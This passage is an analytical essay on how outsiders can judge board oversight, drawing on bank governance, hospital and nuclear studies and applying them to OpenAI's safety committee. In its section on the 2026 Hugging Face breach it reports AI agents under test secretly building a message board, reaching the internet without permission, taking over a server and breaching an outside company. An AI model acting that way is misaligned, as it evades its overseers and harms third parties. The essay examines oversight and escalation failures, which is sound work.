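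They studied 72 American bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. From public filings they built a yearly index with six ingredients:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
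- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and were more profitable. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against reading much into the size of these crisis effects. They also compared each bank with itself in other years, using data for 1995 to 2010. The same rise in the index was associated with 13.2% lower tail risk, so an average loss of 4.7% on the worst days would become about 4.1%.

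It is possible to estimate roughly what the score would have been worth to an outsider before the crisis. The simple comparison between the earlier scores and tail risk in the crisis gives a t-statistic of −2.38, which for 72 banks implies a correlation of about −0.27. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 59% of the safer half of the banks had an above-average score, and so did 41% of the riskier half. The likelihood ratio is:

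0.59 / 0.41 ≈ 1.4

A high score would therefore have raised the probability that a bank was in the safer half from 50% to 59%. This is weak evidence, though stronger than ten years without a disaster. Over the whole period from 1995, the raw correlation between the index and tail risk was not statistically significant, and the link appeared only after Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for differences such as size.

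In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli also reported that high-scoring banks held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. Neither link remained statistically significant in the later version, once they accounted for how different the very largest banks are. It is therefore unclear how the high-scoring banks protected themselves.

The index may partly measure a bank's culture. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores over the following decade, and they did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did. Ellul and Yerramilli take this as a sign that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk, which leads them to take more risk and give their risk officers little power. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2017) found that a bank's score on such an index falls after a "materialistic" chief executive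 replaces a non-materialistic one, and rises after the opposite change.

A governance feature that reflects a bank's caution without causing it can still help an outsider identify cautious banks. But a reckless bank that copied the feature would raise its score without becoming more cautious.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected governance data for 372 American banks in 2006, many of them small. These banks' shares lost 38% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Neither having the chief risk officer on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a significant difference to the loss.

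For 85 mostly larger banks, the filings also gave the risk officer's reporting line. After adjusting for other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that share returns were 24 percentage points higher than at other banks when the officer reported directly to the board, and 28 points lower when the officer reported to the chief executive. They suggest this reflects a conflict of interest, since a chief executive who wants growth may not listen to an officer whose job is to limit risk.

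The 52-point gap is very large, since the average bank in this group lost 26%. However, only seven banks had an officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven beat its predicted return by 70 points for an unrelated reason, the group's average would rise by ten points. The researchers had gathered 19 governance measures, and about one in 20 useless measures will pass the usual statistical test by luck. The result held when they repeated the analysis with other controls and with profits in place of share returns, but each time it depended on much the same 13 banks.

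Data on the same 85 banks offer a hint about risk committees. Having one was associated with returns about 31 points lower, while each meeting it held in the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By these estimates, a committee had to meet more than six times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one. The average committee met about four times. The break-even point is very uncertain because only about 20 of the banks had a committee.

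Past behaviour under stress predicted more than most of the governance measures did. Among the 248 banks that already existed in 1998, each additional 10 points a bank lost in that year's crisis went with about 4.5 points of additional loss in 2007 and 2008. (In a smaller group of 75 banks, the link was not significant.)

### Independent directors and financial experts

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 of the world's largest financial firms, in 30 countries. Firms with more independent boards in December 2006 did worse from January 2007 to September 2008 by the usual measure, share returns, even though independent directors are a standard recommendation for better governance.

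Erkens and colleagues found that firms with independent boards raised more capital during the crisis by selling new shares while prices were low. Such a sale makes the firm's debts safer, which benefits lenders at existing shareholders' expense. When the researchers left out the firms that had raised capital, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer significant. They also checked each firm's estimated chance of default and share volatility before the crisis, and found no sign that independent directors had urged managers to take more risk on shareholders' behalf.

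The firms that raised more capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis than firms that had been performing similarly. Independent directors may therefore have helped their firms survive by accepting a loss for shareholders, as a genuine board would after a credible warning. A rating based on share returns would have scored them lower for it. Share returns are an even worse measure for catastrophic risks because they leave out most of the harm to people outside the company.

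The evidence for this more favourable reading is indirect, because the survival result concerns firms that raised capital, not independent boards themselves. The study also stops in September 2008, before the largest government rescues and some of the worst months. But the reading fits earlier work by the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, whom Erkens and colleagues cite. Most research had found no relation between board independence and firm performance, and they suggested that independence might matter only for rare decisions, such as those in a crisis.

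Financial expertise has a worse record. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse once it began. In a 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues reported that the effect was stronger at larger banks. Aebi and colleagues' data for 372 banks suggest that returns were about 4 points lower for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of directors with a background as bank or insurance executives. That link was weaker or absent in most of their smaller samples.

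Minton and colleagues considered whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything, and concluded that this did not explain the results. The experts seem to have supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Banks that wanted to take such risks may also have recruited directors who understood them. In either case, a director who understands a risk will not necessarily want less of it.

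This also makes Ellul and Yerramilli's index harder to interpret, because it gives a bank a higher score for financial experience on its risk committee. A single score can combine features that have opposite effects.

### Risk officers and new derivatives

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. They studied the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

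The sociologists offer two explanations. The first is that risk experts had come to see their job as getting the most profit for a given amount of risk, which made derivatives attractive to them. Pernell says in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers "rebranded themselves" and aimed to take as much risk as the limits allowed. The second is that the appointment may have made other managers less careful. Pernell suggests in a University of Toronto article that those managers took the new post to mean someone else was dealing with risk.

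But banks may have hired risk officers because they planned to expand in derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli did find that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk management. A bank could also hold more derivatives and still have lower tail risk, since holding derivatives does not necessarily mean losing money on them.

### Why standing may matter more than existence

| Feature before the crisis | What went with it | Main doubt |
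|---|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | More new derivatives (Dobbin and his co-authors) | Banks planning to use derivatives may have hired one first |
| The officer sits on the executive board | No significant difference in returns (Aebi and colleagues) | Share returns may miss other benefits |
| High score for the officer's rank and pay and the committee's activity | Lower tail risk (Ellul and Yerramilli) | May reflect a cautious bank |
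| The officer reports to the board | Higher returns (Aebi and colleagues) | Seven banks |
| More independent directors | Lower returns, but more capital raised (Erkens and colleagues) | Share returns are the wrong measure of safety |
| More financial experts on the board | More risk beforehand, worse performance in the crisis (Minton and colleagues) | Banks that wanted risk may have chosen them |

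The features that did predict which firms withstood a crisis concern how much influence the risk officer has. One reason is that the share of banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished stronger banks from weaker ones (a likelihood ratio of 1). Pay still varied, and even in 2009 the officer was among the five highest-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks.

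Other features no longer help distinguish between firms because the law now requires them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger American banks to have a risk committee, which most already had. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a study of that requirement, raises the possibility that banks treated it as "nothing more than a nuisance", which would be another case of decoupling.

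A risk officer's standing is also harder to fake than a title. A bank can appoint a junior risk officer with little effect on other executives, but an officer with real influence can stop trades that would have earned them a bonus. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between a bank's index score and its share returns outside the crisis years, so investors gave banks little reason to fake a high score.

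However, seniority alone does not seem to be enough. A seat on the executive board made no difference in Aebi and colleagues' data, and a senior officer whose goal is profit may encourage risk, as Pernell describes. The officer's ability to take bad news to the directors without the chief executive's permission may be what matters. This is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from those 13 banks. Firms can also easily redraw a reporting line on paper, so Goodhart's law applies here too.

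### What outsiders could see at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers withdrew $42 billion. In April, the Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, published a review concluding that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. According to the review, managers had not given the board adequate information about risk, and the directors had not held managers to account. The review also found that the Federal Reserve's own supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not made the bank correct the ones they found.

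Silicon Valley Bank had no working chief risk officer for much of 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). The bank disclosed these dates in its 2023 proxy statement to shareholders, so outsiders learned the full timeline only shortly before the collapse. A researcher who checked each December would have recorded a chief risk officer in both 2021 and 2022.

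When the bank failed, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Depositors and investors could not have known this, because American bank supervisors keep such findings confidential. The supervisors did not act on the findings forcefully enough.

A long list can also make it easy to miss the item that matters. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to look like "examination-as-management consulting" and that examiners should focus on the core financial risks that brought the bank down.

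The third sign was a change in one of the bank's models. The bank had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The model subtracted that loss from the bank's value and added a gain for deposits that pay little interest, which become more valuable to the bank when rates are high. The gain depends on how long customers leave their money there.

Suppose a rise in interest rates would cost a bank $12 billion on its bonds and gain it $5 billion on its deposits, assuming the deposits stay for three years. The net loss of $7 billion would breach a $6 billion limit. If the bank instead assumes the deposits will stay for five years, the gain might be $8 billion and the net loss $4 billion, which is within the limit even though the bank owns the same bonds.

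After Silicon Valley Bank breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk, it changed how it measured that risk. In April 2022 it hired a consultant whose report deemed its deposits safer than before, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank's new assumption, that deposits would stay longer, was poorly supported and reduced the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. NASA's looser rule on cracked turbine blades had the same effect.

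Outsiders could not see that change when it happened, and a director might have missed it too. A board paper showing the bank back within its limit would have looked like good news unless it also gave the result under the old assumption.

The clearest public warning about Silicon Valley Bank came from its accounts. By the end of 2022 they showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds the bank meant to hold to maturity, against equity of about $16 billion. An outsider could therefore have learned more from the notes to the accounts than from studying the board. In its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended that supervisors assess both forward-looking risks and relevant financial indicators. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to those accounts would be results from tests of its models, if outsiders could see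 them in full.

### Safety culture at nuclear plants

Staff surveys are another way to learn what an organisation chart doesn't show. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear power sites about safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that affect how people deal with danger. They compared the answers with the plants' performance records. Plants with better survey results also did better on several performance measures at the time, but the evidence about later performance was weaker.

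With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is enough to pass the usual statistical test, but it accounts for only about 6% of the differences between plants. A survey could therefore pass the test and still be a poor guide to any single plant.

The direction of causation is also uncertain, because staff who know their plant has had a bad year may rate its culture lower. Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Koves for the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. That gave them unusual access, but both organisations promote safety culture and had an interest in showing that it matters. None of the plants had a meltdown, so the performance records, like the injury record on the *Deepwater Horizon*, cover only less serious problems.

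Even so, a staff survey can show whether people expect trouble if they report a problem, which none of the banking studies measured. It reveals less about the directors, who may never hear of the problem whether or not staff expect trouble for reporting it.

### Six developers and no common shock

No similar study of AI developers is possible yet. Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX went through the same crisis, that three of them had a risk officer who reported to the board, and that those three came through best. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if the reporting line made no difference, this result would occur by luck one time in 20. A researcher who tried 19 such features, as many as Aebi and colleagues collected, would expect to find about one perfect predictor by luck. A correlation across six companies has to reach about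 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.23 across 72 banks.

The six AI developers also differ in more than six ways, including who elects their directors and how much of their business is AI, so no statistical method could separate the effect of a reporting line from the effects of their other differences. Researchers could adjust for the banks' size, capital and lending because many banks were alike in most other respects.

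No single event has put all six under similar enough strain to show whose oversight works. If one developer handles an incident well and another handles a different incident badly, the second incident may have been harder.

Even a shared crisis would test firms' preparation for only one kind of danger. Banks got into trouble in 2007 because borrowers could not repay their home loans. Silicon Valley Bank held bonds with almost no risk of default, but it failed in 2023 because interest rates rose and its depositors left. Similarly, a board that prepared well for an AI model that helps build weapons might still be unprepared for one that evades its developer's control.

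The evidence from banks is still some reason to start by expecting little from titles, committees and expert directors, and somewhat more from a risk officer whom the chief executive cannot easily silence. Banks' losses in 1998 partly predicted their losses a decade later, so it also makes sense to examine how each developer has behaved in its smaller crises so far.

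## What do escalated disagreements show?

When a safety researcher and a product manager disagree about a launch, they have to escalate the disagreement, which means passing it up to someone who can settle it. In the most serious cases, that should be the board. Each escalated disagreement is a small test of oversight, because someone with authority has received a warning and either changes the decision or doesn't. An outsider who knew how all of these disagreements ended could judge a board fairly well. But outsiders learn at best how many there were, and that number can make a board look better or worse than it is.

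### How often directors disagree with management

Directors of ordinary companies rarely oppose the chief executive. In *What do boards really do?*, Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013) analysed the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. In their working paper, directors disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time and had only one option to consider on 99% of the issues.

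The boards were more active than the 3.3% suggests. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive.

At a rate of 3.3%, a board that considered twelve launches would have a 67% chance of agreeing with management about all of them (0.967^12). A year or two without a recorded disagreement is therefore normal, and is weak evidence about whether the directors would object to a dangerous launch. The rate could be quite different at an AI developer, since the 3.3% comes from state-backed companies. Minutes also leave out any disagreement that the chair and the chief executive settled privately before the meeting.

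The same pattern of few objections and many questions appears at OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that its questions and data requests had led to delays "many other times." Counting only formal objections would miss much of that influence.

Researchers can study dissent more closely in China, where they have data on how individual directors voted. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) used votes from 2004 to 2012 and compared directors on the same board voting on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain why one director objected and another didn't. Directors with more of a career to protect, judging by their age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters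 later gained more directorships and were less likely to be sanctioned by regulators.

Other Chinese evidence is less encouraging. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found that vigilant directors tended to lose directorships and got no long-run reward, possibly because companies prefer directors who don't look closely. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, independent directors vote against management more often after they see a regulator penalise another director in their network for negligence. Some directors may therefore dissent more because they fear punishment than because they understand the risk better.

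Jiang and colleagues also found that dissent improved governance mainly because shareholders, creditors and regulators learned of it and reacted. The SSC need not publish its decisions, so outsiders might never learn of a dissenting vote there.

### Why more reports can mean better management

Most disagreements start well below the board, and hospitals offer the best evidence on how useful a count of staff reports is. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer medication errors, but they had higher recorded error rates.

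An interviewer who had not seen the figures found that nurses on some units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses on others expected blame. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. The study covered only eight units, and nobody could count the unreported errors, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested the same idea on whole hospitals in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, using about 5.9 million incident reports from English hospitals. Reporting rates were not significantly linked to death rates or patient satisfaction, and hospitals that reported more incidents faced fewer legal claims per bed. Staff reported more where they thought the hospital kept reports confidential and told them what happened after a report. A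 regulator who ranked hospitals by their number of reported incidents would partly be ranking them by candour, and would put some of the most candid at the bottom.

A low count of escalated disagreements at an AI developer is just as ambiguous. If none has reached the directors, staff may agree with the company's decisions, they may be afraid to object, or a manager may be blocking their objections. Only the first explanation is good news, but the directors see no objections in any of the three cases.

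A board may see few escalated disagreements because employees are afraid to raise them, because they are blocked before they reach directors, or because people really agree. Evidence from elsewhere in the company can help distinguish these explanations. An anonymous survey can detect fear, and comparing engineers' messages with the papers that directors received can detect a blockage. Real agreement should also leave evidence, such as notes of an argument about a launch in which somebody changed their mind.

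A high number of escalations isn't necessarily good either. Staff may escalate trivial matters because no manager below the board is willing to decide them, and a committee that handles fifty small complaints may have less time for a serious one.

### The channel that California requires

California's SB 53 is meant to keep employees' concerns from being blocked. Under the law as given in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a large AI developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can report a concern anonymously. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for AI developers.

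The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors "at least once each quarter", but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

For these reports, the law removes the step at which an executive decides what is important enough for the directors' papers. But the channel has several limits:

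- **Who can use it.** According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who maintains the servers and notices something odd may not qualify.
- **What counts.** The employee already has to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. Somebody who has seen a puzzling event and doesn't know what it means has little reason to use the channel.
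- **How fast it works.** If a company circulates reports on the last day of each quarter, a report from 1 July reaches the directors on 30 September.
- **Which directors see it.** The duty concerns the developer's own directors. At OpenAI that presumably means the board of the commercial company, not the SSC, but the SSC's chair also receives that board's regular papers, so the reports should still arrive.

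The section also doesn't require the directors to decide anything, so a ceremonial board could receive every report on time, note it in the minutes and do nothing else.

The law bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee for disclosing such a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

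### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the clearest view of how warnings travel inside an AI developer. The company published a technical report on it and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models involved were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Many were supposed to work offline and without contact with each other. On 12 May, one agent left a note on an internal server asking others for a missing file, and the server gradually became an unsanctioned message board.

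People at OpenAI had several opportunities to act before the breach:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The company's account mentions no wider response |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
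| 5–6 July | After the server crashed, responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level | They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running | The company resumed its cybersecurity tests |

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

People inside the company had known about the message board for weeks before the crash, and responders had identified it again a week before. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 and 6 July did not know that the message board existed or recognise the significance of the agents' communication. They erased it only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. The warning had not reached even the people running the incident response, let alone the directors. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it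 escalated early signs contributed to the breach.

Hindsight probably makes the advice of 27 June look worse than it was. The test measured how well models could attack software, so responders would have expected some suspicious activity. To judge them fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they handled that month and how many were harmless. In a letter to chief executive Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If those incidents did no damage, staff had a reason to stay calm, but NASA's officials had the same reason to keep flying with damaged seals.

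The decision to resume testing on 7 July is easier to criticise without relying on hindsight. Responders already knew that models under test had taken over an internal server, which nobody had intended, yet they restarted the tests about two days after opening the incident. A cautious person could have first asked how the agents had learned to do this and what else they had tried. Colleagues who had seen the message board could have given part of the answer.

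OpenAI also needed outside help to understand what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity on its own systems, but the company connected the two events only on 20 July, after it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation.

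It is not publicly known what the SSC heard about any of this before the breach. Not For Private Gain raised the question in September. Blumenthal asked Altman when the SSC had learned of the breaches, and whether the company or the board had ever rejected or failed to carry out one of the SSC's recommendations. The answers would reveal more about the SSC than its charter does.

The episode would count against the committee's members if they knew in June that agents were escaping their restrictions and did nothing. If nobody told them, it counts only against the arrangements for warning them. Few directors would expect to hear about a stray note on a test server in May. There is a stronger case that the chair should have heard, before the tests resumed, about the compromise that responders found on 5 July.

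OpenAI has since paused some training and changed its rules for responders. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes it easier for a junior employee to be cautious, because a responder now needs a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it.

The company is also working out which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who can approve a restart. It says its safety governance bodies, including the SSC, have reviewed these changes. But none of the four parts of the new escalation protocol mentions the directors, so the SSC could still hear about a serious incident late even if staff follow the protocol correctly.

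### What happens to people who disagree

Staff learn whether it is safe to object mainly by watching what happens to colleagues who do. At OpenAI, several well-known dissenters have left.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken a back seat to products and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI broke up the team and within weeks announced the SSC, which Altman was to lead. Altman left the committee that September. The disagreement had ended with Leike's resignation, and OpenAI published no decision on whether he had been right.

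After a major security incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the same team, had sent the board a memo about how poorly OpenAI protected its secrets. By his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department gave him an official warning for sending it. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak and denied that his security concerns were the reason. If his account of the warning is accurate, the company punished an employee for taking a concern directly to the board.

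In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. Their requests included an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. SB 53 now provides part of what they wanted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

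These events are more than two years old, and OpenAI has since changed its structure and most of its safety leadership. The dismissals of October 2026 are better evidence about the company today, although the two sides disagree about what happened.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later the researchers published a letter to the SSC and two advisory groups. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

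In that statement, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they followed the working norms of the time, and that colleagues can no longer tell what is allowed if normal conduct one month is grounds for dismissal the next. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face incident. He said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According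 to the letter, Mikita Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. The dismissals alone are only modest evidence, because a company with genuine oversight might also fire people who leaked secrets, and any company that wanted to remove critics would have a reason to cite confidentiality. But at least two of the three had worked on the investigation of OpenAI's most embarrassing incident, which makes the dismissals harder to see as routine.

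The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. If three colleagues lose their jobs after working with an outside evaluator and nobody clearly explains why, other employees have reason to be more careful about what they say and to whom. SB 53 may not reassure them, because its protections don't cover disclosures to outside evaluators.

Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the summer's petition on slowing AI development, according to the letter. This is some evidence of how freely staff spoke then. If far fewer would sign a similar petition now, that would support the researchers' claim about fear, though people might also decline because their views had changed.

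The letter also brought a disagreement directly to the SSC. The committee could find out whether the company had enforced a clear existing rule, and tell staff what they may share with evaluators, even if it concluded that the dismissals were justified. If it left the whole matter to executives, they would be judging a dispute in which they were a party.

David Robinson's departure became public two days after the first report of the dismissals. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He told NPR that OpenAI's culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

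Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then fixing them. He argued, in passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that this method guarantees periodic failures and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He knew the launch process unusually well, so his criticism deserves weight. But it concerns the company's whole approach, so we can't tell from it whether he took a particular launch to the directors or what they did about it. No connection has been reported between his resignation and the dismissals.

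Resignations can also distort later counts of escalated disagreements. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can either leave or complain, and that complaints may weaken if the people who care most leave first. AI safety researchers can usually find another job quickly. After a wave of departures, fewer disagreements may reach the board, and an observer could mistake the drop for agreement.

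### Which features tell boards apart

How a disagreement ended is more informative than the fact that someone raised it. One useful practice is for the person who decided to write down the concern, the decision and the reasons, and send them to whoever objected. If the directors overruled the objection, they should also record what new evidence would change their minds.

A ceremonial board can write such a document too, but doing so is risky, because if it dismisses a specific warning in writing and the harm then occurs, shareholders and prosecutors will have the document. Lawyers may therefore advise the board to keep its reasons vague, and vague reasons are a bad sign. Written resolutions are also useful at lower levels. If the leaders who handled the crash had seen the reasons for the advice of 27 June, they would have known about the message board.

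It is also informative if directors have sided with the objector against management at least some of the time. Suppose that a genuine board upholds 20% of credible objections and a ceremonial board 2%, and that each objection is independent. These rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the number of objections:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief that oversight is genuine becomes |
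|---|---|---|
| None of 3 upheld | 0.54 | 35% |
| None of 10 upheld | 0.13 | 12% |
| At least 1 of 3 upheld | 8.3 | 89% |
| At least 1 of 10 upheld | 4.9 | 83% |

A genuine board could well reject three objections in a row, but ten straight rejections would be hard to explain. One upheld objection out of ten is weaker evidence of a genuine board than one out of three, because a ceremonial board has had more chances to give way once. A ceremonial board would probably give way on something minor, such as postponing a small product by a week, so how much the company gave up for each upheld objection matters as much as how many were upheld.

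Kolter also testified that the SSC had met no pushback when it used its authority. Executives may have respected the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. A request that executives resisted and then carried out would be stronger evidence of the committee's authority.

Finally, an observer can check whether people who objected are still at the company and whether their careers have progressed. The observer has to compare them with colleagues in similar jobs, because many people leave AI developers for ordinary reasons. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees.

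If 15% of comparable staff leave in a typical year, three or more of ten dissenters would leave by chance about 18% of the time, and five or more about 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that people leave independently, so three dismissals after one investigation should count as closer to one event than three.

Promoting dissenters is harder for a ceremonial board to fake than saying it welcomes dissent, because a promoted dissenter gains the authority to object again. Outsiders can partly check promotions from job titles and the names on safety reports, but they usually can't find out who objected, since people who stay and advance have less reason to make their disagreements public than people who leave.

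## What do delayed, restricted or cancelled releases show?

An AI developer can lose money and customers by delaying a launch, so a delay is harder to do just for show than writing a committee charter. OpenAI and Anthropic have held back several models and cited safety as the reason. How much each case shows about a board depends on what the company gave up, whether directors or executives made the decision, and whether something else could explain the delay, such as an unfinished product, a shortage of computing power, a wish for publicity or pressure from regulators.

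### Two formal requests from OpenAI's committee

The best public evidence that any board has held back an AI model is Zico Kolter's testimony of 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In transcript passages quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter described two formal requests by the SSC for a delay, and other delays that followed requests for more data "prior to final review". Lopatto and Field also reported the two formal requests in their live coverage for The Verge.

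Kolter was under oath, and directors, not executives, made the requests. The mention of a final review also suggests that the committee routinely examines major models before release, although OpenAI's agreement with California does not require the committee to vote on each one.

Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why, and these details largely determine how strong the testimony is as evidence. Suppose the committee had reviewed 20 models by the time Kolter testified, and that a genuine committee would ask for a substantial delay for 10% of models and a ceremonial one for 2%. Exactly two requests would then be about 5.4 times as likely from the genuine committee, which would raise a 50% belief that the committee is genuine to 84%. But if the committee asked only for a few days that the engineers needed anyway, a ceremonial committee might make such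 requests just as often, in which case the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the belief would stay at 50%.

The delays that followed requests for data are even harder to interpret. The directors were exercising judgment if the committee found the evidence for a model's safety too thin and refused to proceed without more. But the review may have taken longer than planned only because the company sent incomplete papers.

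The testimony also helped OpenAI's defence, because an active committee is evidence that the nonprofit still controls the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, gave a less flattering impression when he testified that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". According to Not For Private Gain, there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support the committee's oversight. Lopatto and Field report Kolter as saying that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The committee's part-time members therefore depend heavily on what the company tells them. Peters reported for The Verge that when the committee gained its power to delay launches in September 2024, the company's leaders were to brief it on safety evaluations.

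Kolter's two requests must have come before the better-known cases of August and September 2026, so they cannot explain them.

### Astra's slower development and the August pause

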